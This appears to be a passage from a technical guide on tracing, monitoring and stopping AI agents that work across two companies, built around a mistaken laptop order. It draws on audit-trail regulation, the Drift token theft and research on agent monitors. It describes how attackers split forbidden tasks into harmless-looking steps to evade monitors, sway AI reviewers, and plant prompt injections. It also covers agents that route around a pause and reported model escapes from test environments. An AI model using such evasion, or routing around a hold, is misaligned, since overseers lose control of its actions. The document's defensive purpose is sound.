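| Arrangement | How it works | Who can cheat | What leaks | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared identifier, separate logs | Both companies put the same reference in their own records and compare them in a dispute | Either company, by editing or withholding its log | Almost nothing until a dispute | One extra field |
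| Redacted spans | Each company sends the other its steps, with confidential fields removed | The sender, by omitting or falsifying a step | Tool names, timing and anything the filter misses | An agreed format and a filter that somebody maintains |
| Receipts signed by both sides | Both companies sign the same terms at the handover | Neither can alter signed terms alone, but either can refuse to sign | Only terms that both already know | Keys, a signing program and a rule for unsigned orders |
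| Common repository | Both companies send records to an operator that links them | A company that reports falsely, or the operator | Each company's trading pattern, to the operator and anyone who breaks in | Operator's fees, a common format and security |

A trace ID may be lost when a task passes to another company, so the two companies need a shared identifier that stays with the task. AWS describes a correlation ID for this purpose, which the application creates and passes from end to end. An ordinary purchase order number, such as PO-7731, would work if Company B copies it into every record, including the order tool's.

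The companies can use that shared number to line up their logs in minutes. If both logs show 40 crossing the boundary, the error happened inside Company B. If Company A's log shows 40 going out and Company B's shows 400 coming in, at least one log is wrong, and the shared number doesn't help determine which.

Redacted spans would let Company B show where the quantity changed without disclosing its prompts, but the pattern of calls can still reveal how it does business. If the sales agent queries an outside wholesaler before every answer, Company A can guess that Company B keeps little stock and may start buying from the wholesaler directly.

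Company A also needs some assurance that Company B hasn't altered the spans while redacting them. A method called selective disclosure can help. IETF's *Agent-SD-JWT* (2026), a draft, applies it to agent cards, so that an agent can reveal different capabilities to different clients. The same method would work for spans:

1. Company B replaces each field with a hash of the field and a random value, then signs the list of hashes when the span ends.
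2. It gives Company A the signed list, along with the fields it is willing to reveal and their random values.
3. Company A hashes the revealed fields and checks that the results are in the list.
4. If the dispute reaches a court, Company B can reveal the prompt to an independent expert, who checks it in the same way.

This prevents Company B from rewriting a prompt after the dispute begins. As with any signed log, though, the spans may have been false or incomplete from the start.

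Signed receipts differ from the other arrangements because they can stop the wrong order before anything ships. A receipt for Maria's order might contain these terms:

```json
{
  "order_ref": "PO-7731",
  "product": "LT-14",
  "quantity": 40,
  "unit": "each",
  "total_usd": 48000
}
```

Company A's gateway fills in the fields from the outgoing order and signs them. Company B's gateway checks the signature, signs the same fields and returns a copy. When the sales agent later calls the order tool, Company B's gateway compares the call with the receipt. A call for 400 doesn't match, so the gateway blocks it. Ordinary code, not a model, has to do the copying and comparing.

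The receipt doesn't explain an error inside one company. If Company A's model had already changed an order from 40 to 400, both companies would sign for 400 and Company A would probably have to pay. Company B could also collect Company A's signature and delay its own while it waits for prices to move. Most of the benefit of delaying disappears if signing has a time limit and no order counts until both companies hold a complete receipt.

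Companies that exchange EDI files have used a related method for two decades. AS2, an internet standard from 2005, lets the recipient return a signed receipt with a hash of the file it received. The receipt is good evidence of delivery, but it doesn't show that the recipient's software read the quantity correctly, so an agent's receipt should contain the terms themselves.

A common repository is the easiest arrangement to understand, but companies would find it the hardest to agree on. Openlayer, which sells monitoring for AI systems, says that A2A's developer kits can pass the trace ID along with a call automatically, and that a user who exports both agents' records to its service gets a single trace. Two departments of one company can set this up in an afternoon. Company A and Company B would first have to choose an operator they both trust with their prices and decide who pays it.

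### How US regulators link orders across brokers

The Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT), a database of US trading in shares and options, is a very large working example of a common repository. It was a response to the "flash crash" of May 2010, when share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. Gensler (2023), who then chaired the SEC, recalled that regulators had no readily available consolidated order data that day. Some exchanges kept audit trails, but these varied in scope, format and accuracy. The SEC proposed a rule three weeks after the crash, adopted it in 2012 and approved the plan for the system in 2016.

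A share order may pass through several brokers before it reaches an exchange, and each broker uses its own order numbers. The CAT doesn't need one number for the whole journey. The companies on both sides of each handover report the number that the order had when it passed between them, and a central processor matches the two reports. In simplified form:

| Reporting company | Event | Its own order number | Handover number |
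|---|---|---|---|
| Broker 1 | Receives order from customer | A17 | None |
| Broker 1 | Sends order to Broker 2 | A17 | R5 |
| Broker 2 | Accepts order from Broker 1 | B90 | R5 |
| Broker 2 | Sends order to exchange | B90 | X2 |
| Exchange | Accepts and executes order | E31 | X2 |

The processor can follow the order from A17 through R5, B90 and X2 to E31. If Broker 2 doesn't report accepting R5, Broker 1's report has no match, and the processor flags an error for somebody to correct. A company's own log rarely shows what is missing from it. If laptop orders were reported this way, Company A would report sending 40 and Company B would report accepting 400 under the same handover number.

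Brokers must report by 8 a.m. Eastern time on the next trading day, and they have until 8 a.m. on the third trading day to correct errors. That is fast enough for an investigation but far too slow to stop trading that has gone wrong. Knight Capital lost $460 million in 45 minutes, so reports filed on this schedule would have helped explain the loss only the next day.

### The disputes over cost and privacy

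The CAT now takes in hundreds of billions of records a day, compared with the roughly 58 billion its planners expected. *The CAT's Ninth Life*, an article by the law firm Katten on Mondaq, puts the system's annual cost at more than $248 million, up from a 2016 estimate of $55.8 million. An SEC fact sheet (2026) attributes the increase partly to higher trading volumes than expected.

At 300 billion records on each of 250 trading days, $248 million comes to only about $3.30 per million records. Most of the argument has been about who should pay. A federal appeals court struck down an earlier funding model in 2025, and InvestmentNews' *SEC moves to cut costs for Consolidated Audit Trail after court setback* (2025) reports that the SEC then relaxed some requirements to save money. The SEC's *Order Approving an Amendment to the National Market System Plan* (2026) allowed a revised funding model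 in March 2026, and the SEC approved further savings eleven days later.

Privacy has been as contentious. The original plan required brokers to report customers' names, addresses, dates of birth and Social Security numbers. In 2020 the SEC let brokers replace the Social Security number with a code derived from it, and in 2025 it stopped requiring the names, addresses and birth years of most individual investors. The code still lets regulators connect one person's trades at different brokers, which helps them detect fraud but also means that one database describes the trading of millions of people who have done nothing wrong.

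In April 2026 the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) opened a review of the whole system. In November the SEC proposed to take the system over from the 29 exchanges and associations that now run it. According to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026), Congress would pay for the system, and exchanges and brokers would report substantially the same data as before. Comments are due by 25 January 2027, so the present arrangement continues for now. SIFMA, whose members help pay for the system, supports public funding in *It's Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT*. The change might settle who pays, but it would also give a government agency control of the whole database.

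The CAT shows that thousands of companies can maintain a joined record, but the law compels every broker to take part, and a stock order has a few standard fields. Company A and Company B are under no such obligation, and a conversation between their agents doesn't fit into a few standard fields. They also don't need an operator to connect their records, because a signed receipt immediately gives both companies the same record of the handover. A repository like this makes more sense where tasks pass through long chains of companies that have no contracts with one another and a regulator can require them all to report.

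### Carrying Maria's identity across

A joined record still needs to identify who asked for the order, and a token from Company A's login system means nothing to Company B's. Schwenkschuster, Kasselman and colleagues (2026), in *OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining Across Domains*, define a way to connect the two systems. For Maria's order it would work like this:

1. The purchasing agent's runtime asks Company A's authorization server for a grant addressed to Company B's authorization server. It does this by token exchange.
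2. Company A's server checks its policy and signs a grant that identifies Maria and the agent.
3. The runtime presents the grant to Company B's authorization server.
4. Company B's server checks the signature with a key it has agreed to trust, applies its own policy and issues an access token for the sales agent.
5. The purchasing agent sends its order with that token, and the sales agent logs the identities it contains.

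In Schwenkschuster and colleagues' design, if the sales agent then needs a service at a third company, the agent repeats the procedure at that boundary. Each company still decides which outsiders it admits.

Company B can now use its log to trace the order to a person, which A2A messages alone don't guarantee. If Company A uses a pseudonym for Maria, Company B must rely on Company A to identify her in a dispute. Either authorization server may also change or leave out identity fields when it converts one token into another. Both companies should therefore log the grant's identifier, so that an auditor can match Company A's record of issuing the grant with Company B's record of accepting it.

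This standard is much closer to completion than the proposals for recording chains of agents. Duende Software's *OAuth Identity Chaining, Transaction Tokens & HITL* (2026) reports that the IETF's steering group approved it over the summer, and by late August it was waiting for the RFC Editor to publish it. The IETF lists several implementations, including the open-source login system Keycloak, so a company could start testing it now.

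Identity chaining assumes that the two companies already trust each other's servers. It is harder for an agent to prove its identity and reputation after moving to an unfamiliar platform, a problem that Dey and Viradecha (2026) call unresolved in *Infrastructure for the Agentic Web*. Like Company A's internal tokens, the grant doesn't limit the quantity unless the companies add a limit and check it.

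### Salesloft Drift

An attacker who obtains tokens that cross company boundaries can do great damage, as customers of the Drift chatbot learned in August 2025. Drift, which belonged to the software company Salesloft, chatted with visitors to a customer's website and saved the information it collected in the customer's Salesforce database. Each customer had given Drift an OAuth token to allow this, so one supplier held the tokens to hundreds of companies' databases.

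Salesloft later established that intruders had access to its GitHub account, where it kept its code, between March and June 2025. They then entered Drift's cloud systems and stole the tokens. From 8 August they used the tokens to query customers' Salesforce databases directly and copy contacts, sales records and support cases. They then searched the copied text for passwords and access keys. On 20 August Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled Drift's tokens.

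The best evidence of what customers had lost was in Salesforce's event logs, which recorded the queries made with each connection. Drift's activity log could not show the losses because the thieves were calling Salesforce from their own machines. Google's investigators advised customers to review the Drift connection's activity in Salesforce's logs and to ask Salesforce support for the exact queries. The thieves had deleted their query jobs, but the event logs survived. Salesforce sells detailed event monitoring as an add-on, so customers without it had less evidence of their own and depended more on Salesforce's help.

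Cloudflare, one of the affected companies, published an unusually detailed reconstruction of the intrusion. The intruder explored its Salesforce data for several days, exported the text of its support cases in a little over three minutes on 17 August, and deleted the export job. Cloudflare's staff used the remaining logs to reconstruct these steps and identify which data had been taken. They then searched the company's own copy of the same cases to see what the intruder would find, and replaced all 104 Cloudflare API tokens they found there.

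A full account therefore required records from three companies. Salesloft's records showed how the thieves got the tokens, Salesforce's showed what they queried, and the customer's database showed what the stolen text contained. A contract that gave Cloudflare only its direct supplier's logs would have left out the most useful ones.

A shared identifier might have exposed the theft well before 20 August. If Drift had attached a reference to each query it made and kept a list of those references, Salesforce's log would have contained thousands of queries with no match on Drift's list. To notice this, someone would have had to compare the two during the theft, perhaps daily, and the thieves could have copied old references to hide their queries.

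### When nobody runs the whole task

The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities came out of a conference that Singapore organised in May 2026, and it has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Its companion report on agents treats auditability as one of ten principles and divides responsibility for it among several parties. Developers build logging that captures inputs, tool calls with their parameters, outputs, outcomes and reasoning, and give users a way to inspect what an agent did for them. Companies that deploy agents configure the logging, protect the logs and set up alerts. Where several agents work together, keeping the audit trail coherent across organisations "falls to whoever operates the orchestration layer", the software that assigns work to the agents and coordinates them.

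This rule is sensible inside Company A because one team operates the runtime that connects the purchasing agent, the finance agent and the ledger, and can make all three log the same task ID. If both companies traded through a marketplace that directed their agents, the marketplace could make those agents log a shared task ID too.

The laptop order has no such party, because Company A's runtime chose to contact Company B, and Company B's runtime chose which tools to call. If the orchestrator is whoever started the task, Company A has to keep a coherent trail that includes records it can't see. If it is whoever ran the disputed steps, Company B becomes responsible for the evidence against itself. The Singapore report's allocation doesn't settle this case, though the report acknowledges that no single party can ensure agents are reliable, secure and trustworthy.

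The CAT avoids the difficulty by making each company responsible for reporting its side of every handover. Company A and Company B can write the same division into their supply contract:

- Each company logs the purchase order number, the terms and the time whenever a task enters or leaves its systems, and keeps those records for seven years.
- Orders above $10,000 need a receipt signed by both companies.
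- In a dispute, each company suspends deletion at once and supplies redacted spans within five working days. An independent expert can see the full versions.
- A company that loses a token or signing key tells the other within 24 hours.
- Each company gets the same commitments from any supplier whose tools its agent uses for these orders.

The last term matters if a third company runs the inventory tool. Company A has no contract with that company, so if the tool returned "minimum order 400", Company A relies on Company B having secured the right to see the reply.

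## Monitoring live activity and choosing what a person sees

A contract that gives Company A redacted spans within five working days helps settle who pays for 400 laptops, but the laptops may have arrived by then. To prevent the order, one of the companies has to notice the wrong quantity before the order tool runs. People can't read 600,000 calls a day, so software has to check each call first and pick out the few that a person should see.

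### Five kinds of check, from cheap to expensive

**Fixed rules** compare a call with values or patterns written in advance, which takes little computing time. *Governed MCP* (2026), which describes a design that puts every tool call through six layers of checks, reports that its filter for suspicious text takes an average of 7.5 microseconds per call. At that speed, the invented company could filter a day's calls in 4.5 seconds of computing time. But the filter alone caught only about 13 of 50 hostile prompts in one benchmark, because a rule misses whatever its author did not anticipate.

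A rule for the laptop order could block any order whose quantity or unit differs from what the customer requested. Company A's gateway would compare the outgoing message with the number Maria confirmed, and Company B's gateway would compare the order call with the message it received. As with a token limited to 40 laptops, the number has to come from Maria, not from the agent's model.

**Spending and rate limits** keep a running total. A limit of $50,000 per order would stop a single order of 400 laptops for $480,000, but it would allow ten orders of 40 laptops at $48,000 each. A better rule would hold any order that takes the total for one request above $50,000. This would stop the order for 400, and also the second order for 40.

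Rate limits catch floods of calls. The Aegis gateway, for example, allows each agent 100 requests a minute. An agent that normally makes 300 calls a day could make 144,000 without exceeding that limit, and a single wrong order would not trigger it either.

**Comparison with usual behaviour** can catch problems that nobody wrote a rule for. Microsoft advises companies to establish what is normal for their AI systems and set alerts for deviations. Company B might hold any order more than five times as large as the customer's largest order in the past year. If Company A had never bought more than 50 laptops at once, this rule would hold an order for 400 but let through a mistaken order for 60. It would also hold a genuine order for a large new office, and it can't be used to judge orders from new customers.

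*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, describes Agent-Sentry, a system that learns an agent's legitimate patterns of action from past runs. It compares the agent's actions with these patterns, applies fixed rules on sensitive values, and sends only ambiguous cases to an AI reviewer. On two benchmarks, it stopped 94.3% of the prompt injections (instructions hidden in text that an agent reads) that would otherwise have succeeded, and let 95.1% of harmless runs through. If it let through the same share of the invented company's 20,000 daily tasks, it would interrupt about 980 legitimate ones each day.

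**Checks on sequences of calls** test how steps relate to each other. For example, Company B could hold any order unless the customer had accepted a quote for the same total earlier in the task. This rule would stop the order if the sales agent had changed 40 to 400 after Company A accepted a quote for 40, but it would miss the error if the purchasing agent had asked for 400 from the start and accepted the matching quote.

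*AgentTrust* (2026) describes a system with 170 fixed rules, checks for seven multi-step attacks, and an AI reviewer for ambiguous cases. The rules gave the right verdict in 95.0% of 300 scenarios that the system's developers assembled. A high score on individual calls is weak evidence that the sequence checks work, because testing those requires whole sequences. The seven checks also leave out many other combinations of steps.

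**Review by another AI model** takes the most computing time. At two seconds per review, checking every call would take about 333 hours of model time a day. The reviewer could be told to compare each order with the customer's messages and report any difference in product, quantity, unit or price. Unlike a fixed rule, an AI reviewer might work out that "one for each new starter" means 40 laptops.

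An AI reviewer can misjudge a call, and an attacker can try to influence it through the text it reads. The company should give the reviewer Maria's original request from the log, because the agent's summary might already contain the wrong number. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes one AI agent reviewing another as typical. It reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

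### How much the Aegis test proves

The gateway Aegis relies mainly on the cheaper checks. Yuan, Su and Zhao (2026), in *AEGIS*, describe how it works:

1. A small library inside the agent's program intercepts each tool call and sends it to the gateway.
2. The gateway extracts all the text from the arguments, including text nested up to 32 levels deep.
3. It compares the text with 22 patterns in seven categories, such as database attacks and attempts to read password files.
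4. It applies the company's own rules, and then allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person.

Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a curated set and flagged 6 of 500 harmless calls, a false-alarm rate of 1.2%. Its median delay was 8.3 milliseconds on a local installation, and a gateway elsewhere on the network would take longer.

Aegis's perfect score on 48 attacks is weaker evidence than it seems. Even if the attacks were a random sample of all attacks, the result would be statistically compatible with a miss rate of about 6%. But Yuan and colleagues took them from published techniques rather than sampling at random, and six of the seven attack categories are also categories of pattern that Aegis looks for. The test therefore shows that Aegis recognises known kinds of attack, but not how it would do against someone who had studied its patterns or invented a new method. Yuan and colleagues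 acknowledge that it may miss new variants.

The set also contains no ordinary business mistakes. A mistaken order for 400 laptops is well-formed and has no hostile text, so none of the 22 patterns would match it. To catch it, Company B would have to add a quantity rule in the fourth step.

Yuan and Zhao also helped write *Auditable Agents*, so its citation of these results does not independently confirm them. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence comes from their own tools and that outside replication would strengthen their case.

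### Loops

Some failures are hard to see in any single agent's activity. One is a loop, in which agents keep calling a model, a tool or each other without finishing. The purchasing agent might ask the finance agent to approve a budget, be asked for a better price and return with a new quote, and the two could repeat this all night. Each call looks normal, but the company pays for every model call, and some calls may place orders or send messages.

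*When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a scanner that searches agents' code for loops with no effective limit. It reported 74 possible cases in 6,549 public code repositories, and manual review confirmed 68 of them, in 47 projects. Those projects are fewer than 1% of the repositories, but the scanner can only find loops that are visible in the code. It excludes cases where an agent keeps working within the rules without making progress.

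In one confirmed case, the program kept running as long as the model's output included another web search request. Each search added text to the next model input, so each round cost more than the last. The model could end the loop by giving a final answer, but nothing forced it to.

Most agent frameworks let developers set a maximum number of steps, but Hou and colleagues find that developers leave the limit out, set it badly or put it in a part of the program that doesn't cover the loop. When two agents are involved, each handover may also start a new run and reset the count to zero. In that case, a limit of 25 steps per run would never stop the argument over the budget. The company should count calls and costs by task ID, across all the agents involved.

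*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists three other ways to detect loops:

- **Exact repetition:** The program hashes each recent action together with its result and looks for a match.
- **Similarity:** The program measures how closely consecutive actions resemble each other.
- **Lack of progress:** The program checks whether a measure specific to the task, such as the number of approved items, has changed in the last few steps.

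The first method would miss an agent that keeps placing the same order, because each attempt returns a new order number and the combination of action and result never repeats. For orders, the program should compare the actions alone. The guide suggests telling the agent that it seems to be repeating itself, restoring an earlier state, or giving the user partial results and asking for guidance. Restoring an earlier state doesn't cancel an order that another company has already accepted.

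### Errors that spread

In a cascade, one agent's error becomes another agent's input. If the purchasing agent writes 400 by mistake, the finance agent may reserve money for 400 and a delivery agent may book a larger truck. A person who checks the order against those two records will find that all three agree, because the other two agents relied on the mistaken order.

In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) planted one plausible but outdated notice about a data source in the instructions of the first agent in a group. They did this in six agent frameworks and counted how many agents came to rely on the notice. In five of the frameworks, every agent eventually did, even in some groups where one agent was assigned to review the others' work.

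How far an error spread depended heavily on where it started. In two frameworks where a central agent directs the others, an error in the central agent reached 100% of agents, while an error in an outer agent reached 9.7% in one framework and 15.9% in the other. A company that can check only some messages should therefore start with those from the agents that assign or combine work.

Xie and colleagues also tested a program that screens messages between agents. It splits each message into claims and compares them with claims it has already confirmed. It passes on claims that match and sends contradictory ones back to the sender. Depending on the setting, it passes on uncertain claims with a warning or checks them against other evidence. In tests with planted errors, many of them disguised as company policy or urgent security advice, the final result was free of the error in 89% to 94% of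 runs, depending on how much the program checked. When agents only reviewed their own output, the result was free of the error in 32% of runs.

Some of the results behind these averages were poor. In one framework, the fastest setting kept the error out in only 58.3% of runs with one type of attack. The strictest setting used about 4.5 times as many tokens (the units of text that a model processes) per successful task as self-review, and took 218 seconds instead of 92.

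The most useful result for a company came from switching off the program's ability to block or return errors, so that it could only detect them. Only 3.1% of runs then ended without the error, compared with 2.2% with no protection. An alert does little good if the agents can keep working with the wrong number until somebody reads the alert.

Longer chains do not always make errors worse. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) measured models' own factual errors as three agents refined an answer in turn. The score for unsupported claims fell from 0.422 at the first agent to 0.272 at the last, but accuracy also fell, from 0.789 to 0.769. Refinement may remove some invented claims while losing some correct details. These results are compatible with those of Xie and colleagues, who planted a credible-looking error that later agents had little reason to question.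 A wrong quantity in a well-formed order is more like that planted error than like the errors measured in *Hallucination Cascade*.

### Harmless steps that add up

An attacker, or an agent pursuing a goal in an unexpected way, can split a forbidden task into steps that each look harmless. One agent might export a list of employees, a second might look up salary bands, and a third might send a spreadsheet to an outside address. A monitor that examines each agent separately may classify all three actions as routine.

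Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, tested a way to find such tasks. An ordinary AI monitor first gives each conversation a suspicion score. The system then groups the conversation with earlier ones on similar subjects, including other users' conversations. If a group contains enough moderately suspicious conversations, or one that is suspicious enough by itself, an AI model then reviews the most suspicious ones together.

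The experiment split each of 50 forbidden cybersecurity tasks across several conversations and hid those conversations among harmless traffic. A task counted as caught if the monitor refused any part of it.

| Harmless traffic | Monitor | Tasks caught | Harmless conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times the harmful traffic | One conversation at a time | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 times | Across conversations | 81.1% to 87.2% | 2.35% to 3.09% |
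| 100 times | One conversation at a time | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 times | Across conversations | 65.8% | 1.47% |

The second review added noticeable delay to only about 1% of requests. But both monitors did worse as harmless traffic grew, and real companies probably have far more of it. If 60 of the invented company's 600,000 daily calls are harmful, there are about 10,000 harmless calls for each harmful one. Brown and colleagues also found that an attacker could delay detection by making the pieces look unrelated, using different file names and vocabulary for each. They changed the system to search several related groups at once, but do not claim to have solved the problem.

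A much smaller test supports the same conclusion. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) presents a different system, also called AEGIS, for AI agents on supercomputers. Analyzing each agent separately missed all four attacks in the test, while this system, which also compares agents' activity, caught all four. The test illustrates the problem, but four attacks are too few to give a useful estimate of how often the system would succeed.

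Companies can look for some combinations without AI. If every record contains a task ID and the person or company behind the request, a program can add up the data sent to one outside address or the money committed to one supplier. It could find ten orders of 40 laptops even if a different agent placed each one.

### Fifty-four real alerts among 7,253

Suppose that the invented company applies one check to every call. It detects 90% of the 60 harmful calls and has the same false-alarm rate as Aegis:

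- Real alerts: 60 × 90% = 54
- False alarms: 599,940 × 1.2% = about 7,199
- Total: about 7,253 alerts a day, of which 0.7% are real

A reviewer would go through about 134 alerts for each real one. If it takes ten minutes to investigate an alert properly, the company needs about 1,209 hours of work a day, or 151 people. Reviewers would probably also stop reading carefully, as the testers in Anthropic's experiment did.

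Better detection would hardly change this, because a check that caught all 60 harmful calls would still produce 7,199 false alarms. For half of the alerts to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.009%, or one harmless call in 11,000. A test of 500 calls is too small to establish a rate that low. Even the 1.2% rate is uncertain, since 6 false alarms in 500 calls are compatible with a true rate from about 0.4% to 2.6%.

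Making a check stricter can block many legitimate actions while stopping few additional attacks. *Parallax* (2026) used 280 attacks and 50 legitimate cases to test a system that checks agents' actions. The default setting blocked 277 attacks and no legitimate cases. The strictest setting blocked all 280 attacks but also 36% of the legitimate cases. At that rate, the invented company would block about 216,000 harmless calls a day.

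Three changes can reduce the number of alerts to something people can handle.

**Risk-based thresholds** make the check sensitive only where a mistake would do serious damage. Suppose 30,000 daily calls change something, and 50 of the 60 harmful calls are among them. The company keeps the sensitive setting for those 30,000. For the other 570,000, it uses one that catches only half of the harmful calls but has a false-alarm rate of 0.1%.

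**Tiered review** sends alerts from a check that uses few resources to one that uses more. Suppose an AI reviewer forwards 90% of the real alerts and 5% of the false ones.

**Grouping by task** puts related alerts into one case, so a person investigates Maria's order once. Suppose each task produces two alerts on average.

| Stage | Real alerts | False alarms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check on every call | 54 | 7,199 | 7,253 |
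| Risk-based thresholds | 50 | 929 | 979 |
| AI reviewer | 45 | 46 | 91 |
| Grouping by task | | | About 46 cases |

One person could investigate all of these cases in a day, at ten minutes each. But the company now misses 15 harmful calls instead of 6, so it should still record the calls that raise no alert and have people examine a sample of them later.

The rates for the thresholds and the AI reviewer are invented, so a company has to measure its own. It can place known errors among its test orders and count how many reach a person. The calculation also assumes that the AI reviewer makes different mistakes from the first check. If both overlook the same kind of error, the second tier adds less than the table shows.

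Grouping alarms by task helps more when many false alarms fall on the same tasks. If 7,199 false alarms fell at random on tasks of 30 calls each, they would affect about 6,100 tasks, so grouping alone would hardly help. In practice, false alarms often have a common cause. All six false alarms in the Aegis test were legitimate database queries with an "or" condition. An agent that writes such queries all day would trigger the same alarm repeatedly, and the company could remove most of these alarms by adjusting the rule for that one tool.

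### What the reviewer should see

Even a well-chosen alert fails if the reviewer can't tell what is wrong. In Aegis, the reviewer sees the tool's name, its full arguments and the signs of risk. For the laptop order, that would include the 400 but not necessarily Maria's 40. A more useful alert would put them next to each other:

```
ORDER ON HOLD                            Decide by 15:00
Maria asked for:        40 laptops      $48,000
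The agent will order:   400 laptops     $480,000
Reason for the hold:    Quantity differs from the request
If nobody answers:      The order lapses and Maria is told

[Order 40]     [Order 400]     [Cancel]
```

The figures should come from the log and the pending call, not from a summary the agent wrote. The company should also send the alert to someone who can answer it. Maria knows how many laptops she wanted, and Daniel, who owns the purchasing agent, can say whether the company may spend $480,000. A security analyst knows neither, but should get an alert about a stolen token.

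### When to pause, block or record

*No Decision Without a Record* (2026) describes a service that checks a tool call before it runs, then allows it, denies it, or requires a person's approval. The service records each decision with the call's input, the result of every rule, and the policy version. A company can choose among these three responses based on how much harm the call could do, whether anyone could undo it, and how reliable the check is.

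| Situation | Response | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A clear rule forbids the call | Block | The purchasing agent tries to change a supplier's bank details |
| The call may be legitimate but would be costly or hard to undo | Pause | The order is for 400 laptops and the request was for 40 |
| The call is unusual but easy to undo | Allow, record and alert | The agent saves a draft order with a new supplier |
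| The call is routine | Allow and record | The agent checks the stock of a product |

Soto's Splunk post, *Observability Challenges in Multi Agentic Environments*, distinguishes three roles for people that roughly match these responses. A person "in the loop" must approve a step before work continues. A person "on the loop" supervises and steps in when an alert appears. A person "out of the loop" only reads reports afterwards. One agent can work in all three ways, so Maria's agent might compare prices without supervision but need approval for a large order.

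Pausing has its own risks. Aegis suspends the whole agent while it waits and gives the reviewer five minutes, which is too short if the only person who can approve the order is in a meeting. The company has to decide in advance what happens when time runs out. Cancelling a purchase is usually safe, but failing to pay salaries could cause harm, so an agent that pays them needs a backup, such as a person who can make the payments by hand.

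An agent may also treat a pause as a failure and try another supplier, so the gateway should hold similar orders under the same task ID until somebody decides. If the price or quantity changes during the wait, the old approval should no longer count.

It is safest to introduce new rules in stages. For the first two weeks, Company B could have a new rule only record the actions it would have stopped. If the rule would have held 300 legitimate orders, Company B can fix it before customers are affected. This trial doesn't suit a rule against something that could ruin the company on the first day.

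### Who may stop an agent

Blocking one call may not be enough if the agent keeps trying other ways to do the same thing, or if someone has stolen its credentials. The company then has to stop the agent. Knight Capital's staff spent part of their 45 minutes trying to repair a router while it was still trading, which is a good reason to decide beforehand who can switch a system off.

It should be easier to stop an agent than to restart it. Wrongly stopping Company A's purchasing agent for an hour delays some orders, while leaving it running could cost far more. A reasonable division would be:

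- Maria can cancel her own task at any time.
- Daniel, his deputy and the security staff on duty can each stop the whole agent without asking anyone else.
- Software can stop it automatically after a set number of refused calls or a set amount of spending.
- Only Daniel or his deputy can restart it, after recording the cause and what has changed. If the cause was a security problem, the security team must also agree.

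An attacker could deliberately trigger an automatic stop. If five refused calls shut down the purchasing agent, someone could plant text on a supplier's website that makes the agent attempt five forbidden calls. Stopping only the affected task first would limit the damage, and the company could shut down the whole agent if the same thing happened in other tasks.

A stop button that only closes the agent's main program may leave subagents running, tokens working until they expire, and an order waiting in a queue. The company also has to cancel the credentials, stop the subagents and hold the queued work. It should save the agent's current state before anyone deletes or restarts the agent, because investigators may need that state.

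When Company A's purchasing agent orders from Company B's sales agent, neither company can stop the other's agent. Each can refuse the other's calls at its own gateway, but it can cancel an order already accepted only if the other side honours the cancellation. Their contract should therefore name a contact who can hold a shipment at any hour.

The two companies can test all this with a drill. On an ordinary working day, someone places a harmless test order, asks the person on duty to stop it, and measures how long it takes for every program at both companies to stop working on it.

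## Reconstructing an incident and auditing a sample of tasks

Suppose both companies keep the records described so far but have not yet switched on signed receipts or quantity checks. The next morning, Maria gets a delivery notice for 400 laptops and calls Daniel. Someone has to find out what happened, and the first hour matters most because a hurried restart can permanently erase evidence.

### The October 2026 practices

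The closest thing to official guidance is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), from NIST, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Its ten voluntary practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision, but may also apply to companies that deploy such agents. They followed a summer in which several AI companies' models escaped from test environments and broke into real organisations (Johnson, 2026, *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*). An agent that buys office equipment is a much milder case, so a company can borrow the method without treating the document as a binding standard.

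The practices fall into five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. In the "respond" stage, collecting and analysing evidence comes before shutting the agent down, and Hale (2026), in *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents*, links the two steps with "then". But the agencies want organisations to apply all ten practices throughout an incident, so the numbering is not a strict sequence. If an agent is still emptying an account, staff should block it before copying any evidence.

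The agencies recommend monitoring for unexpected activity and validating and securing the monitors themselves. Johnson adds that they caution against relying only on other AI systems to watch an agent. Validating the monitors also matters in an investigation, because the absence of an alert about order 8841 means little until somebody has confirmed that the monitor was running at 14:02 and receiving the order tool's calls.

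The agencies define a "control incident" as significant uninstructed actions by an agent that compromise the operator's policies or controls. They give unauthorised financial transactions as one example. Actions caused by an attacker's hidden instructions don't count, because the attacker instructed the agent. Whether the laptop order meets the definition therefore depends on its cause, which nobody knows on the first morning. Company B should open the same investigation either way and should also investigate near-misses, such as a wrong order that a gateway held.

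Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, objects that the practices leave victims exposed. The practices do recommend giving affected outsiders a way to report problems and coordinating with them. But voluntary practices give Company A no right to see Company B's logs, so Company A's contract with Company B still matters more.

### Stopping the agent without losing evidence

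Closing a program erases whatever it kept only in memory, which may include the current conversation, unsent log entries and a list of queued calls. The agencies recommend single-use infrastructure where possible, which leaves an agent fewer places to hide something between tasks. But it can also erase more evidence, because deleting a machine after each task deletes its temporary files unless the company copies them elsewhere first.

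A safer order is:

1. Block the agent's outgoing calls at the gateway. The program keeps running but can't change anything through that route.
2. Pause the program and copy its memory and disk.
3. Record which credentials it holds, then cancel them.
4. Stop the program and its subagents.

If the agent can reach other systems without going through the gateway, staff have to cancel its credentials first. They should disable a service account rather than delete it, because deletion may remove the link between the account's identifier and its name in older logs.

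Investigators can question a copy of the agent that has no access to live systems. Nobody should ask the agent to explain itself in the original conversation, because the question and answer would become part of the evidence, and the agent might try to repair the damage.

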